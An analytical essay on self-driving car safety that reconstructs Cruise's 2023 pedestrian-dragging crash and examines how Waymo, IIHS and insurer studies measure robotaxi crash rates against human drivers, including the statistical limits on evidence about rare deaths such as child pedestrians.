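Cruise was General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of October 2, 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had hired both firms and redacted parts of the technical analysis before publication. Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford University, says Exponent is known for working with defendants. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from the same material and is much more critical of the car.

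The empty robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when their light turned green. A woman then walked into the crosswalk ahead against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The robotaxi's software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and predicted that she would be out of the car's lane in time. The car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she crossed in front of it. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

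She cleared the robotaxi's lane, as predicted, but oncoming traffic then stopped her in the Nissan's lane. The robotaxi was tracking both her and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But its software checked only whether either of them would enter the robotaxi's path, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph, and about two seconds later she landed in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it. Some Cruise staff later called it unrealistic to expect the software to track a person through such an impact. Koopman replies that a collision throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

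By this time the software was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It still detected something in the road ahead, and it treated unidentified objects as possible pedestrians, so it could brake without reliably classifying her. But it sent the brake command only 0.25 seconds before impact, and the car slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman emphasises Exponent's calculation that a brake command at the moment she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have stopped the car in time.

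No real system reacts instantly, so the car probably could not have avoided hitting her once she had landed. But if it had reacted in 0.3 seconds and braked at 7 m/s², as in the earlier ten-metre example, it would have hit her at about 7 mph instead of 18.6 mph. It could have done even better by slowing down when she first entered the crosswalk, as Koopman says it should have.

The dragging followed from a different error. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* explains that after a collision, the software either stopped the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar sensors could pick up only one raised leg, and the track put her beside the car instead of in front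 of it. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of the emergency stop required for a frontal impact.

The car stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her and started moving again 0.05 seconds later with her underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, where the rule required it to stop, but the software didn't accept the location because of an error in its map. The car reached 7.7 mph before her body made a wheel slip, which caused the software to stop it. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A side camera showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

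Cruise also had remote assistance staff, who respond when a driverless car requests guidance. They connected while the car was already pulling over, too late to stop it from setting off. The software had not waited for their response, so their delay didn't cause the dragging.

Exponent says that the unsteady classification did not affect the decision to pull over, because after a collision the software treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a pedestrian. The car moved because its tracking put her in the wrong place and a rule relied too heavily on that one estimate. Staying put unnecessarily would only have blocked a lane for a while, so Cruise had no good reason to let the car move until it was fairly certain that nobody was underneath. Koopman suggests that after any crash with a pedestrian, the car should wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe to move.

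Cruise's crash rate couldn't have exposed this weakness beforehand. The company said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. It later estimated that a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could have recurred as often as every 10 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. Even at that rate, a fleet would have about a 61% chance of driving five million miles without such a crash, so a clean record over that distance was weak evidence that the danger didn't exist.

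The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify a shutdown given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly described the crash as an extremely rare event. He was probably right, but a good overall record was a poor reason to leave the same rule running in the rest of the fleet once the company knew how it could harm someone.

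The official crash data were incomplete as well. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman notes that Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A reader would have learned that a robotaxi hit a pedestrian after another car did, but not that it then drove on with her underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars in November. NHTSA's investigation drew on two crash reports and on two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

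### Where the failures were alike

All three cars detected what they were about to hit, Uber's more than five seconds before impact. In each case, a rule or setting in the software turned a doubtful judgement into dangerous driving. Some of these rules had sensible purposes. Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms, and Cruise wanted its cars out of the way of traffic. But the rules worked badly when the information they depended on was wrong.

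A better classifier would have helped in Tempe, where the car's response depended almost entirely on how it labelled the object ahead. It might have made no difference in Phoenix, if Koopman is right that the car had correctly identified the object as a pole. In San Francisco, Cruise had already programmed its software to treat unidentified objects cautiously, but the car still dragged a woman because it had her position wrong. Standard detector scores would have penalised Uber's labels, but they would give full marks for correctly labelling a pole even if nothing stopped the planner from steering the car into it.

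Uber relied on a safety driver to step in, and her inattention is a large part of why the woman died. The Waymo and Cruise cars had nobody on board to brake when the software made a mistake.

Crash rates missed the three weaknesses for different reasons. Uber's safety drivers could correct the software before anyone was hurt, and Waymo's collision injured nobody. Cruise's failure was too rare to show up reliably in the miles Cruise had driven. More driving would probably have exposed the problem, but only by injuring more people.

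Engineers could have tested for each weakness directly by sending a dummy across the road away from a crosswalk, having a car pull over beside an unprotected pole, or placing a dummy low in front of a car's bumper. Uber did something similar in simulation after the Tempe crash. It changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, and to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, then replayed the crash. The new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her.

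## How crash rates are measured and what they show

A targeted test can find only the weaknesses that people have thought to look for. Placing a dummy low in front of a bumper is an obvious test now, but it was much less obvious before a Cruise car dragged a woman along a street. Crash counts, however, include injuries caused by an odd reflection, an unusual costume or three small errors at once, even if no engineer imagined the cause.

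A fleet's injury record also measures the combined result of the four factors in the harm formula directly, so nobody has to estimate them. It includes injuries caused by bad planning and mistakes by remote staff, and it reflects the injuries avoided because the software never drives drunk or tired.

Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271.3 million rider-only miles, or one every 39 million miles. The 95% confidence interval excludes a true rate above about one every 19 million miles. That limit covers every weakness the cars have with pedestrians, known or unknown, on the streets where they drove. The invented classifier described earlier, which mislabelled one child in 100, would have injured about 27 children over the same distance. Waymo similarly argues that, over this many miles, pedestrians regularly step out from behind parked cars, so cars that couldn't cope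 would have a much higher crash rate. This argument is good for common situations but weaker for rarer ones.

### From crash reports to a crash rate

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that companies must file under NHTSA's standing order, which covers crashes in which the automation was running within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly for finding defects, so they are hard to use for statistics. Companies often file several reports on one crash and completely redact some descriptions of what happened. Waymo publishes the report numbers it counts so that other researchers can check its selection. It leaves out cases in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data don't count such vehicles either.

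Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. Waymo voluntarily publishes its own, reporting 92.1 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and official traffic estimates from the areas where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. This adjustment is large, and the national estimate behind it may not fit every city. Without it, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably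 makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

Waymo then weights the benchmark by location. Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. If robotaxis do 70% of their driving in the centre, their benchmark should be 4.8, because average human drivers would crash that often on the same mix of streets. Waymo makes this adjustment using many small map areas. It can't do the same for time of day, because the traffic estimates are annual averages.

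The last step is to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that travels 100 miles and then collides with somebody else's car has the same crash rate as each of them. Comparing its one crash per 100 miles with their one crash per 200 would make it look twice as dangerous. This mistake is easy to make because official summaries usually list crashes. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

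### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's total was lower by about 841 crashes, or 82%.

The same calculation for crashes that seriously injured or killed someone gives about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. That gap is too wide for chance to explain, even with a count as small as three, which is consistent with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. The data cover too few miles to support a separate conclusion about deaths, and they combine many versions of the software.

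Waymo also sorts its crashes by type. The table gives the largest groups of injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
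| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Secondary (following an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 59% fewer |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes and are the type in which it improves least on human drivers. Waymo counts all collisions regardless of fault, and even a perfect driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind while waiting at a red light. In Los Angeles County, 82 of the 186 Waymo crashes reported in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026).

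Waymo's injury-crash rate is below the human benchmark in all five cities, by 65% in Los Angeles and by up to 90% in San Francisco. Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, said in a comment published by Waymo (2026) that this consistency supports the conclusions.

Waymo also claims that at least 841 people avoided injury, counting one person for each crash avoided. This claim goes a little further than the data because it assumes that human drivers would otherwise have driven all the same miles, including those the robotaxis drove empty.

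### A second count, from crash descriptions

In *Rise of the machines*, released in July 2026, three IIHS researchers started from the same federal reports but removed minor crashes from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total. They read the companies' descriptions of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on its side.

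The researchers began with 1,692 records and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that weren't on public roads, weren't crashes or happened under manual control, leaving 736. They judged 159 of these worth reporting, or possibly so, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo cars. Those cars drove about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

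The judgements are subjective, but they agree reasonably well with police involvement, which the federal data recorded in 68% of the crashes the researchers called reportable, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest.

The results for pedestrians and cyclists are much less certain. The researchers give a rate ratio, which is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so a ratio below 1 means Waymo's rate is lower.

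| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

At the human rate, Waymo would have had about four pedestrian crashes and two or three cyclist crashes. It had one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. These counts are consistent with a pedestrian crash rate anywhere from 97% below the human rate to 69% above it, and a cyclist crash rate anywhere from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times as high. One more or one fewer crash would have changed these comparisons a lot, and the researchers had to make a judgement about each crash. Across all the companies, they considered 33 of 39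 collisions with pedestrians too minor to report.

Waymo's own figures for pedestrians and cyclists are far more precise, partly because they cover more than five times the distance. They also use a much higher human benchmark. Waymo expects human drivers to have 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, while the police data in *Rise of the machines* give a rate of 0.05, or about 0.07 after allowing for unreported crashes. With the lower benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes with cyclists over Waymo's 271.3 million miles instead of 65, and about 34 with pedestrians instead of 93. Waymo had nine with cyclists and seven with pedestrians, which is 55% and 79% fewer. This comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because its cars do more of their driving on dense city streets with many cyclists and pedestrians.

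The gap seems to come mainly from San Francisco. After the same adjustment for unreported crashes, the IIHS data give human rates of 1.96 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost identical to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49. For San Francisco, the IIHS rate is 1.87 and Waymo's is 6.71. Some difference is reasonable, because the IIHS researchers included Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. But the San Francisco benchmark accounts for more than half of the 1,023 injury crashes that Waymo expects from human drivers. With the lower San Francisco rate, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%.

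### Crash types and insurance claims

Both studies depend on Waymo's mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) needs no mileage because it compares only the kinds of crashes that self-driving cars and human drivers have. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which a vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones.

Jang also compared how often cars rear-end other vehicles with how often other vehicles rear-end them. Human drivers as a group do both equally often, since every two-car rear-end crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit. Driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle rear-ended them. Abrupt braking might make this ratio look better by causing more vehicles to hit driverless cars from behind, though Jang found no sign of this in the data.

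The study gives a reason for caution about crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model's answer matched in only seven of them. Human readers may be harder to mislead, but the IIHS researchers relied on the same kind of text. Their finding that Waymo rarely hits others from behind is more convincing because it is consistent with Jang's ratio, which is based on the points of contact.

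Insurance claims are another measure. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, counted liability claims, which people make against whoever they hold responsible for their injuries or damage. Its first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That study found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

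Insurance claims are a better measure of responsibility than crash counts, because a driver who runs into a stopped Waymo has little basis for a claim against the company. Other people file the claims, so the count doesn't depend on what Waymo reports to NHTSA. The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car. The reductions barely changed, at 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage isn't mainly due to its cars being newer. But Waymo's director of safety research co-wrote both studies, and they still rely on the company's mileage figures.

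### Testing the criticisms

Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of self-driving safety and that researchers lack the raw data (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Waymo replies that it publishes its crash and location data. Outsiders can repeat Waymo's calculations, but they can't check the mileage against the cars' own logs or watch the video Waymo uses to decide whether an airbag went off in a third vehicle.

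However, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold to reverse the result, since human drivers would have 182 injury crashes in about 48 million miles. Hiding crashes would be risky, because other drivers, the police and insurers know about most of the serious ones and NHTSA can investigate missing reports. The more realistic worry is that Waymo makes many small choices about method. Most are public and defensible, but the San Francisco benchmark shows how much one of them can affect the result.

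A stronger objection is that robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to be hurt. Hatlestad (2026) writes in *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. Koopman told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis. If both carry one passenger half the time and none otherwise, a robotaxi averages half an occupant and a taxi, counting its driver, averages one and a half.

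Waymo accepts that empty seats account for some of the drop in injury crashes, but points out that its figures include people outside the car and that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and empty seats also can't explain why Waymo's cars injure so few pedestrians.

Jang gives a rough idea of how much empty cars lower the injury-crash rate. In 167 driverless crashes serious enough to compare with police-reported ones, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes when the driverless car had people in it and 14% when it was empty, or 28% overall. If every Waymo crash carried the 44% risk, Waymo's injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, which is still 72% below the human benchmark.

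Empty miles also matter because a robotaxi may have to drive to its passenger before the trip starts, while someone who drives to work covers the distance once. The airbag figures don't account for this. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, it had 182 injury crashes while providing only about 136 million miles of passenger travel. People driving themselves would have had about 511 injury crashes over that distance, so the reduction per mile of passenger travel is 64%. This figure is fairer for a passenger who would otherwise have driven, but not for one who would have taken a human-driven taxi, which also drives empty between fares.

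Critics also object that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Waymo says its comparison shows how its cars affect current road safety, and for that purpose bad drivers belong in the benchmark, since some robotaxi passengers would otherwise have driven drunk. But a careful, sober driver shouldn't assume that taking a Waymo would cut their risk by 82%. A benchmark for careful drivers is hard to build because nobody knows how many miles drunk or distracted people drive.

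As a hypothetical example, if drunk drivers caused a fifth of all injury crashes while driving very few of the miles, excluding them would lower the benchmark from 3.77 to about 3.0, and Waymo's reduction would be 78%. The benchmark for the most careful drivers would be lower still. To match Waymo, they would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

Waymo and the IIHS researchers both leave out freeways for self-driving cars and human drivers alike, which is fair, but their results don't cover the freeways from which California has barred Waymo. A subtler problem is that the remaining roads include both fast and slow ones. In *Rise of the machines*, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. None of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, but at least 20% of the human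 ones did. These are shares of crashes, not miles, so they don't show how much each side drove on fast roads, but they suggest that the human data come from a rather different mix of streets. Waymo's weighting by location should correct some of this, but it compares areas of a city, and a single area can contain both a main road and a quiet side street.

A crash rate measures the cars together with the staff who help them remotely. Missy Cummings, who runs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim is incomplete without information about what those staff do. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice. The combined rate is fine for judging the service as it runs today, but it would be a less reliable guide if Waymo gave each member of staff many more cars to look after.

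Until NHTSA changed its rules in June 2025, companies had to report any property damage, however slight. They must now report a crash without injuries if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, or if it causes less but the self-driving car hit something or no other vehicle was involved. A light scrape must therefore be reported if a Waymo hits another car, but may not be if the other car hits the Waymo. Waymo (2025) accepts that the new rule may be suitable for finding defects, but the company stopped comparing its rate for all crashes with a human benchmark because no human data follow the same rule. Companies must still report injury and airbag crashes, so the change doesn't affect the main results.

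The new rule affects trends in the total number of crashes, because minor crashes that once counted no longer do. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo had about 57 crashes per million miles in 2023 and fewer than six in 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to the rule.

Suppose the harshest assumptions all hold: people report every injury crash to the police, the lower San Francisco benchmark is right, and every Waymo crash is as likely to hurt someone as those with people on board. The human total then falls from 1,023 to about 425 and Waymo's rises from 182 to about 284, which still leaves Waymo's rate a third lower. The first assumption is certainly false and the second is probably unfair to Waymo, so the true reduction should be a good deal larger. The crash data leave little doubt that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers on the streets where they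 operate, but the size of the reduction is less certain than the 82% figure suggests.

### Tesla, Zoox and other operators

Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to November 19, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo has most of the cars, so without mileage the count shows little about their safety. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had 18 crashes in the state by early October, but that number alone can't show whether it is safer than Waymo or far more dangerous.

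The IIHS researchers calculated a crash rate only for Waymo because they found that other operators publish very little mileage data or none. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper in January 2026 that there wasn't enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's driverless services to draw any conclusions. Tesla's published crash comparisons are for its supervised cars, and the four driverless Cybercab crashes in Austin are hard to interpret without knowing how many driverless miles the cars drove.

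Waymo's crash record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, because the cars differ too much. Waymo's and Zoox's cars use lidar, but Tesla's don't. Each company also writes its own software and chooses which streets its cars drive on. William Riggs, who studies self-driving cars at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems crash less often than human drivers, but that nobody can say the same of the industry as a whole.

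Crash rates can differ so much between companies that Waymo's record would have been a poor guide to Cruise's safety. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operation in San Francisco and found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, although each had driven only about a million miles or less. In later IIHS data, researchers counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that were reportable or possibly so. If Cruise had driven a little over five million driverless miles by the time it stopped, as its own statements suggest, that is roughly eight crashes per million miles, compared with 1.56 for Waymo in San Francisco and 2.40 for human drivers in the region. The regional figure is too low a benchmark for Cruise, which drove mostly on busy city streets.

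A new operator could produce useful evidence fairly quickly if it published its mileage. After a million driverless miles without an injury crash, the 95% confidence interval for its crash rate would run from zero to 3.7 injury crashes per million miles, just below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77. With one injury crash, the operator would need about 1.5 million miles for the upper limit to fall below that benchmark. In Phoenix, where the benchmark is 1.95, it would need nearly two million miles even with no injury crashes. The IIHS researchers want companies to be required to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether anyone was supervising the car.

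## Rare and severe harms that a crash rate cannot show

A million miles without an injury crash is informative because human drivers on Waymo's streets have one about every 265,000 miles. But someone dies on American roads only about once every 84 million vehicle miles, and a child on foot dies only about once every 19 billion. A fleet could be far more dangerous to children than human drivers are and still go years without killing a child.

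### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the rate is *r* deaths per mile, the fleet would have *rn* deaths on average over that distance, and the chance of having none is *e*<sup>−*rn*</sup>, provided that deaths occur independently and the rate stays constant. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves plausible:

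$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 30 million miles without a death, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the death rate at about three per 30 million miles, or one per 10 million. The true rate may be far lower. The limit given earlier for a new operator with a million miles and no injury crashes was 3.7 injury crashes per million miles. It was higher than the three this rule would give because that interval allowed a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

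Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, used this reasoning to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Both worked at RAND, an American research institute. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads while vehicles travelled nearly 3 trillion miles, which is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet must drive this far without a death:

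$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred self-driving cars travelling day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. When Kalra and Paddock made this calculation for RAND, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. RAND puts the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

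The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail the test. It would have 1.5 deaths on average over that distance, and a 78% chance of at least one. One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Passing shows only that the fleet is no worse than human drivers. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the random variation in a count is roughly its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles.

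### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The national death rate has risen slightly since 2013, to about 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, so the same calculation would now require 252 million miles without a death. Waymo has driven farther than that, but its miles included at least one death.

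At least two fatal crashes involved Waymo's driverless cars in that period. In January 2025, an empty Waymo and the car behind it were waiting at a red light in San Francisco when a human-driven SUV hit them at high speed. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes this as the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle and says it was not Waymo's fault. The federal crash report, which the tracking site Platform Aeronaut republished as *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), gives the Waymo's speed as 0 mph.

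The other crash happened in Tempe in September 2025. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports that Waymo said its empty car was turning right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. Less than a second later, another vehicle hit the motorcyclist, and its driver fled. On these accounts, neither death happened because a self-driving car failed to recognise something.

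Two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles are consistent with a true rate of 0.09 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or from 92% below the national death rate to more than double it. The comparison is rough. The national figure counts each death once, while Waymo's count includes every fatal crash in which its cars were hit, which makes Waymo look worse. But the national figure also includes freeways and fast rural roads, where crashes are more often deadly, and this makes Waymo look better.

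Leaving out the crashes that Waymo didn't cause would make its count zero and its upper limit about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly below the national rate. But the national rate would then have to leave out deaths that no driver caused, such as when a pedestrian steps out too late for anyone to stop. That would lower it, perhaps below Waymo's limit.

Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it doesn't report them separately. With two fatal crashes, it would need about 529 million miles to show that its rate is below 1.19 per 100 million miles. A third fatal crash would raise this to about 652 million, and it may already have happened. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported that in August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane.

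The better evidence on deaths is indirect. Waymo has 95% fewer crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, and it would be odd if deaths did not fall too. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a car that doesn't speed or drink will avoid many crashes that speeding and drunk drivers start. Crashes by human drivers also can't include the kind that only software would cause, as when Cruise's software pulled over with a woman under the car because of a tracking error.

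### Child pedestrians

The problem is much worse for harms that make up a small share of all deaths. NHTSA's *Children* (2026) reports that 172 pedestrians aged 14 or younger were killed in 2024. Vehicles travelled about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the human rate was one such death per 19 billion miles. At that rate, average American drivers would have killed 0.014 child pedestrians over 271.3 million miles.

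A fleet with no such deaths over that distance could therefore have a true rate about 212 times the human one (3 divided by 0.014). The table repeats the calculation for other harms, using counts from NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) as well.

| Harm | US count in 2024 | Human rate | Expected in 271.3 million miles | Multiple of the human rate that a count of zero would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian of any age killed | 7,080 | One per 466 million miles | 0.58 | 5 |
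| Child pedestrian injured | 6,615 | One per 499 million miles | 0.54 | 5.5 |
| Child pedestrian killed | 172 | One per 19 billion miles | 0.014 | 212 |
| Pedestrian under five killed | 56 | One per 59 billion miles | 0.005 | 650 |

Over the distance Waymo has driven, a record of no child deaths would be surprising only for a fleet at least 212 times as deadly to children as human drivers. A fleet 50 times as deadly would have a 49% chance of driving that far without killing a child, and a fleet 100 times as deadly would have a 24% chance. A fleet would have to drive about 57 billion miles without killing a child to show that it is no worse than human drivers. Waymo reported 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and its cars added about 92 million in the same four cities over the next six months. At that pace, 57 billion miles would take about three centuries.

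Waymo says its software has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, including simulation. If a person drives about 500,000 miles in a lifetime, the road miles alone amount to about 540 lifetimes. Over that distance, the software would encounter many red-light runners and people stepping out from behind parked vans. But human drivers kill a child on foot only about once in 38,000 lifetimes of driving, so 540 lifetimes are too few to show whether the software does so less often.

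The national average is an imperfect benchmark for Waymo, which drives where many people walk. At the national rate, drivers would have injured about six pedestrians over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on its own streets is 93 pedestrian injury crashes. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, it is about 63, or 11 times the national figure. The lower IIHS benchmarks give about four times the national figure. If child deaths vary in the same way, human drivers on these streets would have killed between 0.06 and 0.15 children, and a fleet with no child deaths could still be between 20 and 54 times as deadly to children as human drivers. This correction is rough, because city centres may have fewer children among their pedestrians, and slower traffic kills fewer of the people it hits.

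About 38 child pedestrians are injured in the United States for each one killed, so a fleet dangerous enough to kill three would normally also injure about 115. Waymo's cars had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians of any age. At least one involved a child, a nine-year-old who suffered minor injuries in a school zone. With so few injury crashes, Waymo's cars cannot have a general tendency to hit children at anything like 20 times the human rate.

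A crash rate can't rule out a weakness that usually kills when it appears. Human drivers who hit a child have often braked first, though late, so many more children are injured than killed. A car that fails to recognise a child at 40 mph may not brake at all. Such a weakness could cause an average of three deaths per 271.3 million miles, with hardly any minor injuries beforehand to warn of it. At that rate, there would be about a 5% chance that it had caused none so far.

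### Cruise's cars and children

In 2023, Cruise had both a favourable crash comparison and internal evidence of a weakness with children. Cruise (2023) reported 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, nearly all driven in San Francisco. Only one caused a reported injury. Five involved vulnerable road users, and in all five the person came into contact with a stationary car.

Cruise compared this record with that of ride-hail drivers in the same city. Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports that researchers from two universities recorded 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco between 2016 and 2018, leaving out some faster roads. They used instruments in the cars to detect crashes, including minor ones that nobody would have reported to the police. The drivers had 64.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise judged that 66 crashes in the study carried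 a meaningful risk of injury, or 11.8 per million miles.

On September 27, 2023, Cruise announced in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) that its cars had 65% fewer collisions than the ride-hail drivers, 94% fewer in which they were the main contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. The benchmark was sensible in that it covered the same city and the same kind of work. The 94% figure is weaker, because Cruise assumed that the human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes instead of judging each one.

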